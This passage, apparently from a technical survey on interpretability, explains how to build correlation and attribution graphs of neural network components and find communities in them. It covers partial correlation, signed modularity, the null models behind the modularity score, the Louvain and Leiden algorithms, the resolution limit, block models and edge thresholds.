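One reason is that correlations spread along chains. Suppose node A drives B, B drives C, and each of these pairs has a correlation of 0.9. The correlation between A and C must then be at least 0.62, and it is 0.81 if the relationships are linear and A affects C only through B. The graph therefore also links A directly to C, which turns the chain into a triangle. Community detection looks for densely connected groups, so extra triangles can make a network seem more modular than it is.

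Removing weak edges does not reliably solve this. Masuda, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Introduction to correlation networks*, give an example with two chains. In the first, the direct links have correlations of 0.7 and 0.6, and the indirect link has 0.4. In the second, the direct links have 0.3 and 0.4, and the indirect link has 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 removes the first chain's indirect link but also removes every link in the second chain. Any threshold low enough to keep the second chain's direct links also keeps the first chain's indirect link.

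Partial correlation is a more principled remedy. To compute it for two nodes, one predicts each from all the remaining nodes by linear regression, then correlates the prediction errors. In the linear chain, this gives zero for A and C. As Masuda and colleagues explain, the method needs at least as many inputs as nodes and gives noisier estimates than ordinary correlation. Researchers can usually generate more data from a neural network, so noise is less of an obstacle than in brain scans.

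Partial correlation can hide a group of neurons that nearly duplicate each other. If ten neurons all have pairwise correlations of 0.9, their partial correlations are only 0.11, because the other eight neurons already predict most of what any two have in common. Partial correlation also corrects only for variables that are nodes in the graph.

### Shared input in transformers

Two nodes can also correlate because they share an input. This is normal in a transformer, where all the attention heads in a layer read the same residual stream. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) measured a head's activity at each token by the norm (length) of the vector the head adds to the stream, and correlated these norms between heads. They report that shared input inflates the correlations within a layer by orders of magnitude.

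Their correction is to regress out the norm of the residual stream. They fit each head's activity as a linear function of the stream's norm, subtract the fitted values, and correlate what is left. For heads i and j and stream norm s, the result is

(rᵢⱼ − rᵢₛrⱼₛ) / √( (1 − rᵢₛ²)(1 − rⱼₛ²) )

If both heads have a correlation of 0.7 with the stream's norm and nothing else in common, their correlation with each other is 0.49, and the correction reduces it to zero. If their correlation with each other is instead 0.6, the correction reduces it to 0.22.

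The norm is only one number, though, and the residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so two heads that respond to the same direction in the stream still share an input after the correction. Strong correlations within layers remained in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and heads. *Transformer Connectomics* attributes these correlations to the shared stream.

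### Negative correlations

Regressing out a shared signal can turn a positive correlation into a negative one. If the two heads above had a correlation of 0.4, less than the 0.49 that the stream's norm alone would produce, their correlation after regressing out the norm would be −0.18. Other negative correlations reflect real inhibition. For instance, the familiar-name features of Claude 3.5 Haiku should rarely be active on the same prompts as the features they suppress.

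The ordinary modularity score Q cannot handle negative edges. Its usual null model predicts the strength of each edge from the weighted degrees of its two nodes, and positive and negative edges cancel in those degrees. In an example from *Partitioning signed networks* (2018), a node with four positive and two negative links has a weighted degree of 4 − 2 = 2. If a network consists of two pairs of nodes, with edges of +1 inside each pair and −0.5 between all nodes of different pairs, every weighted degree is zero, and Q is undefined because it divides by their sum.

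Researchers can avoid this by squaring the correlations or taking absolute values. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.8, as do neurons 3 and 4, and every correlation between the pairs is −0.7. Squaring gives edges of 0.64 within the pairs and 0.49 between them, and maximising Q puts all four neurons in one community. Grouping them makes sense if the pairs represent the same quantity with opposite signs, such as brightness and darkness, but is misleading if they do alternative jobs, such as processing French text and processing computer code.

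Setting negative correlations to zero splits the same four neurons into two communities. *Transformer Connectomics* sets them to zero partly because its correction can create artificial negative values. This can discard much of the data. *ISBC* (2026), which converts text embeddings into short binary codes, built a graph from 43 pairs of bits that were active together more often than chance. Another 77 pairs had negative phi coefficients and did not affect the communities, though the published graph shows them as an overlay.

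Zeroing negative correlations can also put negatively correlated nodes into the same community. If A and B have a correlation of −0.5, but each has a correlation of 0.4 with C, zeroing leaves a chain from A through C to B. Maximising Q then groups all three.

A signed modularity score uses the negative edges as evidence for keeping nodes apart. *Analysis of community structure in networks of correlated data* (2008) separates the positive and negative edges and gives each set its own null model. In the form used by Zamani Esfahlani, Jo and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity maximization as a flexible and generic framework*, the score is the sum of

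(A⁺ᵢⱼ − P⁺ᵢⱼ) − (A⁻ᵢⱼ − P⁻ᵢⱼ)

over all pairs of nodes in the same community. A⁺ contains the positive edge strengths, A⁻ contains the sizes of the negative ones, and P⁺ and P⁻ are the strengths that the null models predict. The best communities have more positive correlation and less negative correlation inside them than expected.

In the example with A, B and C, grouping all three gives a signed score of 0. Separating B from A and C gives 0.12 after division by the total edge strength, so A and B go in different communities, and C fits equally well with either. Some versions of the score weight the positive and negative parts differently, which matters when one kind of edge is much more common.

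Zamani Esfahlani and colleagues point out that the null models still treat edges as independent, even though correlations constrain each other, as in the chain above. They mention an alternative, a uniform null model in which every pair of nodes has the same expected correlation.

For sparse features, phi can't fall far below 0. If the features in the table never fired together, phi would be −0.05, barely different from the 0 of an unrelated pair. A signed score built on phi would hardly distinguish pairs that never fire together from unrelated pairs.

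### Similar inputs and similar effects

Two neurons can respond to the same inputs and affect the output in different ways. They can also respond to different inputs and have the same effect, as when one neuron detects a loop, another detects a straight stem, and both raise the score for the digit 9. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested how much this matters for finding communities. They compared "upstream" measures, which depend on how inputs drive the neurons, with "downstream" measures, which depend on how the neurons affect the output:

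| Measure | Type | Two neurons are similar if |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | upstream | their activations vary together across inputs |
| Input sensitivity | upstream | the same small changes to an image affect both |
| Output sensitivity | downstream | small changes to either affect the ten class scores in the same way |
| Loss Hessian | downstream | the effect of one on the network's error depends on the activation of the other |

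The two sensitivity measures take the dot product of the two neurons' gradients on each image. The Hessian measure uses the second derivative ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ, where L is the error and hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations. Lange and colleagues averaged each measure over the dataset and then took the absolute value, so opposite signs on different images can cancel. They also normalised each measure S by dividing Sᵢⱼ by √(SᵢᵢSⱼⱼ), which made eight measures. Normalised covariance is the absolute value of the Pearson correlation.

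The researchers trained more than 300 fully connected networks to recognise handwritten digits. The basic design had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and other networks were wider or deeper. For each hidden layer and each measure, they searched for the communities with the highest Q.

Communities from different upstream measures usually agreed, as did those from different downstream measures, but upstream and downstream communities in the same layer had little in common. Since many different groupings can have nearly the same Q, Lange and colleagues also scored the communities from each measure on the graphs of the others. The overall pattern was the same, and it persisted in wider and deeper networks.

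Training produced only part of this pattern. Much of the agreement among the downstream measures already existed in untrained networks, while the upstream measures agreed only after training. Training also slightly increased the agreement between the two types.

Correlated activity is therefore weak evidence that neurons contribute to the output in the same way, at least in these networks. Lange and colleagues note that digit recognition may not have a modular solution, and that the two types of measure might agree better in larger models with more structured tasks.

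They also varied dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. Dropout raised Q more than penalties on large weights did, especially for the upstream measures, although its effect relative to the penalties was much smaller in wider networks. They had expected dropout to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. The number of communities hardly changed, but the neurons within each community became near copies of each other. A correlation graph can therefore have a high Q because neurons are redundant, even if the network doesn't divide the task into parts. Lange and colleagues suggest that the same redundancy may explain why Filan and colleagues found that dropout also made weight graphs more clusterable.

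### Activity and weights in the same network

In a recurrent network, the same neurons can be the nodes of both an activity graph and a weight graph. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti computed Q for both graphs on two tasks in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization* (2025). In one task, a network of 40 neurons had to remember two independent bits. In the other, a network received the sum of two chaotic signals and had to separate them.

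Tomoda and colleagues divided each network's neurons into two halves before training. They then trained the network to do its task while minimising the mutual information between the halves, a measure of how much the activity of one half reveals about the other. The activity graph used absolute Pearson correlations. The weight graph used the absolute weights between each pair of neurons, added over both directions. Q measured how well the two halves were separated in each graph:

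| Training | Q from activity | Q from weights |
|---|---|---|
| Memory task | 0.299 | 0.114 |
| Signal separation | 0.375 | 0.088 |
| Signal separation, no penalty on large weights | 0.380 | 0.013 |

The highest possible Q for two groups is 0.5. If the halves have equal total edge strength, the signal-separation scores mean that about 88% of the correlation strength but only 59% of the weight strength lies within the halves.

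Both graphs reflect the training. Without the mutual-information term, Q from activity was −0.016 in the memory task, and Q from weights was −0.005 in the signal-separation task. But Q from activity is a poor guide to Q from weights. Removing the penalty on large weights barely changed Q from activity but brought Q from weights close to zero. Q from activity also rose earlier in training. Since the training directly discouraged the halves from sharing information, the high Q from activity is not evidence that networks become modular by themselves.

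In 10 of the 20 memory runs, Q computed from the weights stayed below 0.1. In one of these runs, described by Tomoda and colleagues, one half of the network handled both bits, while the neurons in the other half were noisy and had little correlation with each other. The halves shared little information, as the training required, but they had not divided the task between them.

Weight-based and activity-based graphs can disagree in language models too. *Transformer Connectomics* compared the strengths of edges between attention heads in GPT-2 small and found a correlation of −0.03 between the two kinds of graph across the whole model, but about 0.20 within the middle layers and within the late layers.

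## The modularity score and the algorithms that maximise it

Dividing an interaction graph into communities requires a score for comparing divisions and an algorithm for searching through them. The most common score, Newman and Girvan's Q, compares the graph with a random one, so the choice of random graph affects which communities researchers find.

### Deriving Q

Q is the share of edge strength that lies inside communities, minus the share that would lie inside the same communities if the edges fell at random. Without the subtraction, putting every node in a single community would give the maximum score of 1, as Newman and Girvan (2004) point out in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*.

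Newman (2016), in *Community detection in networks*, starts with the simplest way to place edges at random, which gives every pair of nodes the same chance of an edge. This works badly because it ignores that some nodes have far more edges than others. The usual null model, the configuration model, keeps each node's degree and randomises the rest, as if every edge were cut in half and the loose ends joined at random. A graph with m edges has 2m ends, and kⱼ of them belong to node j. Each of node i's kᵢ ends meets an end of node j with probability of about kⱼ/2m, so the expected number of edges between the two nodes is kᵢkⱼ/2m.

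The score adds up the difference between actual and expected edges over all pairs of nodes in the same community:

Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − γ kᵢkⱼ/2m) δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the edge between i and j, and δ is 1 if the two nodes are in the same community and 0 otherwise. Dividing by 2m turns the total into a share, since the sum counts every edge twice. In a weighted graph, m is the total edge strength and kᵢ is the weighted degree. The original score has γ = 1. For calculations by hand, it is easier to add up one community at a time:

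Q = Σ_c [ L_c/m − γ (K_c/2m)² ]

where L_c is the edge strength inside community c and K_c is the sum of its nodes' degrees.

Take two triangles joined by one edge. The graph has 7 edges, so 2m = 14. If each triangle is a community, each contains 3 edges, and its nodes have degrees of 2, 2 and 3, which add up to 7. With γ = 1, the score is

Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 6/7 − 1/2 = 5/14 ≈ 0.36

Six of the seven edges lie inside the communities, compared with an expected half under the null model. Modularity is exactly 0 if all six nodes are in one community and −0.17 if each node is in its own.

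The resolution parameter γ sets the weight given to the expected edges. The division into two triangles scores 6/7 − γ/2, while the single community scores 1 − γ. The single community is best when γ is below 2/7, and the best division breaks up the triangles when γ is above 7/3. Researchers rarely know the sizes of the communities beforehand, so they cannot tell which γ is right. *Community detection in networks: A user guide* (2016) describes the common workaround of varying γ and looking for divisions that change little over a range of values.

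Newman and Girvan reported that networks with strong communities typically have a Q between 0.3 and 0.7. Random graphs can also reach these values, so a Q of 0.4 is little evidence of communities unless it is compared with the Q of random graphs.

### Louvain and Leiden

The number of possible divisions grows so fast with the number of nodes that checking them all is impossible for any but the smallest graphs. Maximising Q is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm finds the best division quickly for every graph. In practice, researchers use approximate methods that improve a division step by step. These rely on a simple rule. If two communities have an edge strength of e between them, merging them raises Q whenever

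e > γ K₁K₂/2m

so two communities should merge if they have more edges between them than the null model predicts.

The Louvain algorithm starts with every node in its own community. It goes through the nodes and moves each one to the community where it raises Q most, until no single move raises Q. Then it turns each community into one node of a smaller graph and repeats the process. In the two-triangle graph, joining the two nodes of degree 2 in one triangle raises Q by 0.10. Once the triangles are complete, merging them would lower Q by 0.36, so the algorithm stops.

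Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found a serious defect in this procedure, which can produce communities that are internally disconnected. Suppose a community consists of two groups of three nodes that are linked only through a seventh node. If the seventh node later moves to another community, no path within the original community connects the two groups. Yet each of the six remaining nodes may still have most of its edges within the community, so moving any one of them would lower Q. The algorithm never tries moving a group of three together, and once it has merged the community into a single node, it cannot split the community again.

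In the six large networks that Traag and colleagues tested, up to 16% of Louvain's communities were disconnected, and up to 25% were badly connected, meaning that splitting them would have raised Q. Running Louvain again from its own result raised Q but produced more disconnected communities. In an interaction graph, a disconnected community could combine two unrelated mechanisms, and ablating it would damage both. Traag and colleagues warn of a similar error in biology, where researchers often assume that the members of a community share a function.

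The Leiden algorithm adds a step between moving the nodes and shrinking the graph:

1. Move single nodes to better communities, as in Louvain. After the first pass, revisit only nodes whose neighbours have moved.
2. Refine each community. Start again from its single nodes and merge them only within that community, and only if they are well connected to it. The algorithm picks at random among the mergers that raise the score, with larger gains more likely.
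3. Turn each refined piece into one node of the smaller graph. Pieces of the same community start out together, but later moves can separate them.

Every community that Leiden returns is connected. Repeatedly rerunning the algorithm from its own result also leads to a division in which moving any subset of a community elsewhere would not raise the score. After only one run, however, Leiden had a higher percentage of badly connected communities than Louvain, and the percentage was lower only from the second run on. Leiden's first run was about 2 to 20 times faster than Louvain's on the networks tested. The gains in Q were small, for example from 0.826 to 0.839 on a network of scientific co-authors, so the main reason to use Leiden is the quality of the individual communities. Bushnaq and colleagues chose it for LIB graphs because of its speed.

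### Spectral clustering

Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which minimises the normalised cut (n-cut) instead of maximising Q. The n-cut is the sum, over all clusters, of the edge strength leaving the cluster divided by the total degree of its nodes. In the two-triangle graph, each triangle has one edge leaving it and a total degree of 7, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7.

Minimising the n-cut exactly is also too hard, so spectral clustering solves an easier version of the problem. The user first chooses the number of clusters, k, and the method computes k eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph. Each node's entries in these eigenvectors serve as its coordinates, and a standard clustering method groups nodes that lie close together. The n-cut can't be used to choose k, because a single cluster containing every node has no edges leaving it and so always has the lowest possible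 value, 0. Maximising Q doesn't require choosing k in advance, because Q's null term penalises large communities.

If there are q clusters with equal total degree, the two scores are related by

Q = 1 − 1/q − (n-cut)/q

For the triangles, this gives 1 − 1/2 − 1/7 = 5/14 again. The formula also gives a rough Q for Filan and colleagues' digit classifiers. With 12 clusters and about 70% of each cluster's edge weight leaving it, Q would be about 0.22, compared with about 0.15 for the shuffled networks. For a fixed number of equal clusters, n-cut and Q rank divisions in the same order, but the two scores treat unequal clusters and different numbers of clusters differently.

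Newman's *Modularity and community structure in networks* also uses the leading eigenvector of the matrix with entries Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m to help maximise Q. The signs of the eigenvector's entries divide the nodes into two groups, and the method repeats this within each group until no further split raises Q. The number of communities therefore doesn't have to be chosen in advance.

### Null models for layered graphs

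The configuration model allows an edge between any two nodes. In a LIB graph, edges run only between adjacent layers, so the null model places much of its expected edge strength between nodes that cannot share an edge.

*Modularity and community detection in bipartite networks* (Barber, 2007) adapts modularity to graphs with two kinds of nodes and edges only between the kinds, such as people and the events they attend. A pair of adjacent layers has the same form. If node i has degree kᵢ on one side and node j has degree dⱼ on the other, Barber's null model puts kᵢdⱼ/m expected edges between them and none between nodes on the same side. The expected number is twice as large as in the standard model because all m edges must run between the two sides.

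With two layers, the two scores are closely related. Let R_c and B_c be the total degrees of community c in the first and second layer. Then

standard Q = Barber's Q − Σ_c ((R_c − B_c)/2m)²

The standard score therefore penalises communities whose edges are unevenly spread between the layers. The two scores are equal if every community has the same total degree in both layers.

Leicht and Newman (2007), in *Community structure in directed networks*, adapt modularity to graphs whose edges have a direction. Their null model predicts kᵢⁱⁿkⱼᵒᵘᵗ/m edges from j to i, where kᵢⁱⁿ counts the edges entering i and kⱼᵒᵘᵗ those leaving j. An edge from a node with few outgoing edges to a node with few incoming ones is therefore more surprising than an edge in the opposite direction. In one test, they built a random graph with 32 nodes in which only the direction of the edges distinguished two groups. Maximising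 the undirected score failed to recover the groups, while maximising the directed score misplaced one node. In a two-layer graph, where all edges point from one layer to the other, the directed score is identical to Barber's.

The score printed in the LIB paper differs from all of these. It includes only pairs in adjacent layers, as it should, but it keeps the standard null term kᵢkⱼ/2m. It also divides the sum by 2m although it counts each edge only once. The rotated two-layer graph from the earlier example, with edge strengths of 0.6 within the pairs and 0.4 between them, shows the effect:

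| Score | Expected strength between adjacent layers | Q, one community | Q, two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | kᵢkⱼ/2m = 0.25 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Barber | kᵢdⱼ/m = 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Leicht and Newman | kᵢⁱⁿkⱼᵒᵘᵗ/m = 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Printed LIB formula | kᵢkⱼ/2m = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.175 |

In the standard score, the expected number of edges between layers is low, but the edges expected within each layer make up for this. The printed formula leaves out pairs within layers without raising the expected number of edges between layers. With two layers, it equals half of Barber's score with γ = ½, so it favours larger communities, and here it ranks one big community above the two pairs. An undivided graph should score 0, but the printed formula gives it 0.25.

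With more layers, the null term becomes weaker if m is the strength of the whole graph. In a six-layer graph with equal strength between all adjacent layers, the formula corresponds to a γ of 1/10 (counting, for each node, only the edges between the two layers in question). The formula may contain a notation error, because software for the Leiden algorithm normally maximises the standard score. If so, the communities in the LIB paper would have the biases of the standard null model instead of this one.

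The standard score has a different bias in deep networks, where it can be high only because nearby layers are connected and distant ones aren't. Consider six layers in which every node connects equally strongly to every node in the next layer, so there are no groups to find. Let the total strength between each pair of adjacent layers be 1, so m = 5. Cutting the network in half between the third and fourth layers leaves 4/5 of the edge strength inside the halves, compared with 1/2 expected under the null model. Q is therefore 0.30, at the lower end of the range that Newman and Girvan considered typical of strong communities. The directed score is 0.32.

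A null model that keeps each node in its layer removes this effect. *Community detection in directed acyclic graphs* (Speidel, Takaguchi and Masuda, 2015) uses one that randomises the edges but preserves each node's layer and its numbers of incoming and outgoing edges. If edges run only between adjacent layers, this is equivalent to applying Barber's null model to each pair of adjacent layers separately. The two halves of the six-layer network then score exactly 0. The method also allows edges that skip layers, so it could be used on a graph of a transformer's components.

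Speidel and colleagues found that the choice of score often made little difference to the scores in real networks. They divided a gene-regulation network of the bacterium *E. coli*, with 328 nodes and 5 layers, by maximising the standard score. The division's layered score was 0.6998, slightly more than the 0.6988 they got by maximising the layered score directly. But of the node pairs that shared a community in at least one of the two divisions, only 67% did so in both. In a citation network of physics papers, the figure was only 29%. These networks have strong communities, with scores of about 0.6 to 0.7. In an interaction graph with a score near 0.3, an effect as large as the one in the six-layer example could account for the whole result.

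### The resolution limit

Q can also miss obvious communities in an ordinary graph. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, demonstrate this with a ring of cliques. A clique is a group in which every node connects to every other. In their example, 30 cliques of five nodes form a ring, with a single edge between neighbouring cliques. Each clique has 10 internal edges, so the graph has 300 + 30 = 330 edges, and each clique has a total degree of 22. One community per clique gives

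Q = 30 × [10/330 − (22/660)²] ≈ 0.876

Merging neighbouring cliques in pairs gives 15 communities, each with 21 internal edges and a total degree of 44:

Q = 15 × [21/330 − (44/660)²] ≈ 0.888

The pairs score higher, although only one edge joins the two cliques in each pair. The null model predicts 22 × 22/660 = 0.73 edges between two cliques, so one edge is more than expected and, by the merging rule, merging them raises Q. The prediction falls as the graph grows, because each clique's 22 edge ends could connect to more nodes. With 22 or fewer cliques, merging would not have raised Q. Whether two groups count as one community therefore depends on the size of the rest of the graph. Fortunato and Barthélemy estimate that communities with fewer than about √(m/2) internal edges are at risk of being merged, even if they have hardly any edges to the outside. Here that threshold is about 13, and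 each clique has 10 internal edges.

Raising γ to 2 separates the cliques, since the null term between neighbouring cliques is then 1.47. But real communities differ in size. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) reports that maximising Q tends both to merge small communities and to split large ones, and that no γ seems to avoid both problems in realistic graphs.

Another remedy for the resolution limit is to compare the graph with a constant instead of a random graph, as in the Constant Potts Model that Shilov and colleagues used. For each community, this score takes the number of internal edges minus γ times the number of node pairs. Merging two five-node cliques joined by one edge adds 1 internal edge and 25 node pairs, so it raises the score only if γ is below 1/25, however many other cliques there are. Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope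 for resolution-limit-free community detection*, prove that only a limited class of methods avoids the resolution limit. However, γ now has to match the scale of the edge strengths, and the score no longer corrects for nodes with unusually high degrees.

The resolution limit may affect interaction graphs less than the ring, because they usually have many weak edges. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, tried a version of the ring in which each clique spreads the same outgoing strength evenly over all the other cliques. With 30 cliques, the edge strength between any two is 2/29, or about 0.07, which is far below the predicted 0.73, so merging cliques never raises the modularity. Removing weak edges from an interaction graph could therefore bring the resolution limit back.

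### Many divisions with nearly the same score

Even when the best division is the obvious one, many others can score almost as well. Good and colleagues show that if a graph consists of k groups of similar size, merging two of them lowers Q by at most 2/k², which is 0.005 for 20 groups. If the 20 groups form a chain, there are 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, ways to divide it into connected pieces. If every group has edges to every other, there are about 52 trillion. The more communities a graph has, the less the best division stands out. Dense weighted graphs are among the worst cases, so an interaction graph that escapes the resolution limit has more of this problem.

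This also explains why approximate algorithms reach high scores so easily, and why two of them can give different communities for the same graph. *Graph Neural Networks for Community Detection in Graph Signal Analysis* (Cavoretto, De Rossi and Montini, 2026) applies nine clustering methods to the street network of Bologna. Five of them scored between 0.89 and 0.92, but the number of communities they found ranged from 33 to 57.

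High-scoring divisions also differ in their large communities. Good and colleagues sampled high-scoring divisions of a bacterium's metabolic network, which has 482 nodes, then kept the nine largest communities in each division and merged the rest into one. If the divisions had disagreed mainly about the small communities, merging should have made them much more alike, but the average distance between them fell by only 0.05%. A single run of Leiden is therefore weak evidence that a particular group of neurons belongs together. Groups that recur across many runs would be better evidence.

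The maximum Q also depends on the graph's size. A ring of 10 five-node cliques has a Q of 0.81, and a ring of 20 has 0.86, though the cliques are equally separate in both. Good and colleagues mention a graph of 118 million web pages with a Q of at least 0.984, and suggest that such values may show only how different the web is from a random graph. Similarly, a wide neural network could have a higher Q than a narrow one without having more separate communities.

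### Fitting a block model instead

Peixoto (2021) argues that most of these problems come from using a descriptive method to answer an inferential question. Maximising Q describes where a graph has more edges than expected, but researchers usually want to know what structure produced the edges. Peixoto recommends answering that question by fitting a model of how the graph arose, which also provides a statistical basis for separating structure from randomness.

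The standard model for this is the stochastic block model. It assigns each node to a group and gives each pair of groups r and s its own edge rate, ω_rs. Fitting the model means finding the groups and rates that make the observed graph most probable. The degree-corrected version multiplies each rate by kᵢkⱼ/2m, so that nodes in the same group can have very different degrees.

Newman proved that maximising Q is equivalent to fitting a special case of this model, in which all groups have the same internal rate ω_in and all pairs of different groups have the same rate ω_out. So Q implicitly assumes that communities are statistically alike, and it may do badly when they aren't. The proof also gives the right value of the resolution parameter:

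γ = (ω_in − ω_out) / (ln ω_in − ln ω_out)

The ring of 30 cliques has about 27 times as many edges within cliques as the configuration model predicts, and about 0.094 times as many between them. The formula gives γ ≈ 4.8, which is easily high enough to keep the cliques in separate communities. On a new graph the rates are unknown, but they can be estimated from a first division, then used to update γ and divide the graph again, repeating as needed.

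The full block model suits layered graphs better than Q does. Nodes in the same layer have no edges to each other, so a group within one layer has an internal edge rate of zero. Such a group can never contribute positively to Q, but a block model can represent it through its high rate of edges to a particular group in the next layer. A module that spans several layers would then appear as a chain of groups.

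Block models have weaknesses too. *A Review of Stochastic Block Models and Extensions for Graph Clustering* (2019) notes that fitting them is likely to be slower than community detection, and that the basic model also has a resolution limit, which Peixoto later removed with a hierarchical version. The models described here treat edges as independent counts, but interaction strengths are continuous, and those based on correlations constrain each other. A researcher would need a block model designed for such data.

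### Is Q measuring the right thing?

A more basic objection comes from researchers looking for selection theorems, results about the kinds of structure that optimisation tends to produce. They regard Q and the n-cut as ad hoc measures borrowed from graph theory. In their view, a network is modular if its parts exchange little information, and a score based on the weights can miss this completely. A theorem about such a score might not apply to the property that training favours.

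Their alternative starts from mutual information. Ordinary mutual information has the same weakness as correlation, because two parts that depend on the same input can share information without exchanging any. Subtracting the information that both parts receive from the input would leave nothing, because everything in the network is a function of the input.

The proposed solution is to intervene. One sets node B to values drawn from its usual distribution, but at random with respect to the input, and records how node C responds:

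I(B→C) = Σ_b P(b) Σ_c P(c | do(b)) log₂ [ P(c | do(b)) / P(c) ]

Here P(c | do(b)) is the probability that C has the value c when the experimenter sets B to b. If B and C are both copies of the same random bit, their ordinary mutual information is 1 bit. But setting B has no effect on C, so I(B→C) is 0. If C instead copies B, I(B→C) is 1 bit.

To turn this into a modularity score, one would divide the network in two in every possible way and measure the information exchanged between the halves. The division with the least exchange gives the modules, and the score is the average exchange over all divisions, divided by this minimum. The proposers acknowledge that this would take far too much computation in a real network, so they suggest sampling the divisions and guiding the search with measures that are faster to compute, possibly including the old graph scores. When they published the idea,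 they had tried the formula only on a thought experiment with coin tosses.

One reader pointed out that it is hard to estimate a distribution over many activations at once. The proposers replied that they could count how often each value occurs in the training data, since the network learned on that distribution. Another reader was uneasy about forcing the activations of a very capable system outside their normal range, and suggested training a second network to predict some activations from others.

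The formula also gives an infinite result if an intervention pushes C to a value it never takes in normal use, because P(c) is then zero. It can miss joint effects too. For example, let C be 1 when exactly one of two random bits, A and B, is 1. Setting B to either value leaves C equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the formula gives 0 bits, even though changing B always changes C. Gradient-based edges have a similar weakness when inputs act together.

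Part of the objection applies only to weight graphs, where even a neuron that never fires can have strong edges. Measuring the edges on data can avoid this, but Q still depends only on the total edge strength inside communities and their total degrees, so it doesn't reflect how many separate nodes carry the connections between communities.

Bushnaq and colleagues wanted a measure that takes this into account. They were looking for parts of the graph with low node-connectivity to the rest. The node-connectivity between two parts is the smallest number of nodes that must be removed to disconnect them. Suppose ten edges connect two groups. If all ten start from the same node, the first group may be passing on a single number, and removing that node separates the groups. If the edges connect ten different pairs of nodes, ten nodes must be removed to separate the groups. Q is the same in both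 cases if the edges have the same strengths. The layer-norm node in a LIB graph is an extreme example, because it has edges to hundreds of features that may otherwise be unrelated.

Computing node-connectivity took too long, so Bushnaq and colleagues approximated it with the modularity score. They took the logarithm of the edge strengths to bring the score closer to what they wanted. They describe their modularity analysis as a first proof of concept.

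## Choosing which edges to keep and how to scale them

Measured interaction graphs are nearly always dense. An RMS attribution is zero only if the attribution is zero on every input, and two unrelated nodes almost never have a correlation of exactly zero in a finite sample. Over 10,000 inputs, chance typically produces a correlation of about 0.01, positive or negative. Two layers of 60 nodes can therefore have 3,600 edges between them. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which traces the errors of language models, describes its matrices of interactions between tokens as too dense to turn into a graph without removing some entries.

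Weak edges can hide communities if there are enough of them. Suppose a graph has two groups of 100 nodes, and each node has edges of strength 1 to five others in its group and edges of strength 0.05 to the remaining 194 nodes. Each node's weak edges add up to 9.7, almost twice the total of its strong edges. The division into the two groups has a Q of 0.16, compared with 0.50 if the weak edges are removed.

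Statistical significance sets a minimum strength for the edges to keep, as in the z-scores of Shilov and colleagues, but with plenty of data this minimum is very low. Over a million inputs, a correlation of 0.01 is ten times its standard error, so a significance test would keep it. Researchers still have to decide how strong an interaction must be to matter, and their choice affects the communities they find.

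### Fixed thresholds and fixed densities

A fixed threshold keeps every edge above a chosen strength. This works best for correlations, which all have the same scale. Gradient-based strengths can differ greatly between layers, so one threshold might keep most edges in one part of the network and none in another. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* therefore prunes each pair of layers separately. It can either use a fixed threshold or keep the strongest edges that together make up a fixed share of the pair's total strength. For example, keeping 90% of the total leaves three edges if the strengths are 50, 30, 10, 5 and 5, but eighteen if the same total is spread evenly over twenty edges.

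Fixing the density means keeping the same percentage of edges in every graph, such as the strongest 10%. Graphs with equal numbers of nodes then have equal numbers of edges, which makes them easier to compare. But this can include non-significant edges in one graph and exclude significant ones from another (van Wijk, Stam and Daffertshofer, 2010, *Comparing Brain Networks of Different Size and Connectivity Density Using Graph Theory*).

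Neuroscientists, who build similar graphs from the correlated activity of brain regions, have studied these choices for longer but have not agreed on a threshold. Adamovich, Zakharov and colleagues (2022), in *The thresholding problem and variability in the EEG graph network parameters*, cite brain-scan studies that used correlation thresholds from 0.1 to 0.8 and densities from 2% to 40%. A common precaution is to repeat the analysis at several thresholds. For example, *Functional Network Organization Underlying Individual Differences in False Feedback Susceptibility* uses four densities from 10% to 25% and reports the results at 15% as its main ones.

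The threshold can change the size of an effect, and Adamovich and colleagues warn that it could also change a study's conclusion. They computed graph measures for 146 recordings of the brain's electrical activity at rest, removing different shares of the weakest edges. When they fitted each measure as a linear function of the threshold, the fits explained a median of 62% of the variation. One measure, the participation coefficient, is high when a node's edges are spread evenly over many communities. People's values on this measure at one threshold did not correlate with their values at another.

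High thresholds can also cut nodes off from the graph. *Optimizing network neuroscience computation of individual differences in human spontaneous brain activity* compares twelve ways of filtering edges and notes that simple thresholds ignore the structure of the whole graph, so they may leave isolated nodes or several disconnected pieces. Some of the alternatives guarantee a connected graph by starting from a spanning tree, a set of edges that connects all the nodes without forming a loop. However, a connected graph may not be what someone looking for separate modules wants.

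The threshold is one of many choices in building a graph, and perhaps few combinations of them are reliable. *Systematic evaluation of fMRI data-processing pipelines for consistent functional connectomics* tested 768 ways of building brain graphs from scans. Only nine met all its criteria, which included giving similar graphs for repeated scans of the same person and detecting real differences between people.

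The most direct evidence about communities comes from Bordier, Nicolini and Bifone (2017), in *Graph Analysis and Modularity of Brain Functional Connectivity Networks*. They generated artificial graphs of 600 nodes with known communities, removed edges from the weakest upwards, and checked how well three algorithms, including Louvain, recovered the communities. In graphs without noise, removing weak edges never improved recovery, and removing too many made it worse. They then simulated noisy brain scans of 20 to 60 people and built graphs from the correlations. As they removed edges from these graphs, recovery first improved, because most of the weak edges were spurious, and then got worse as real edges were lost.

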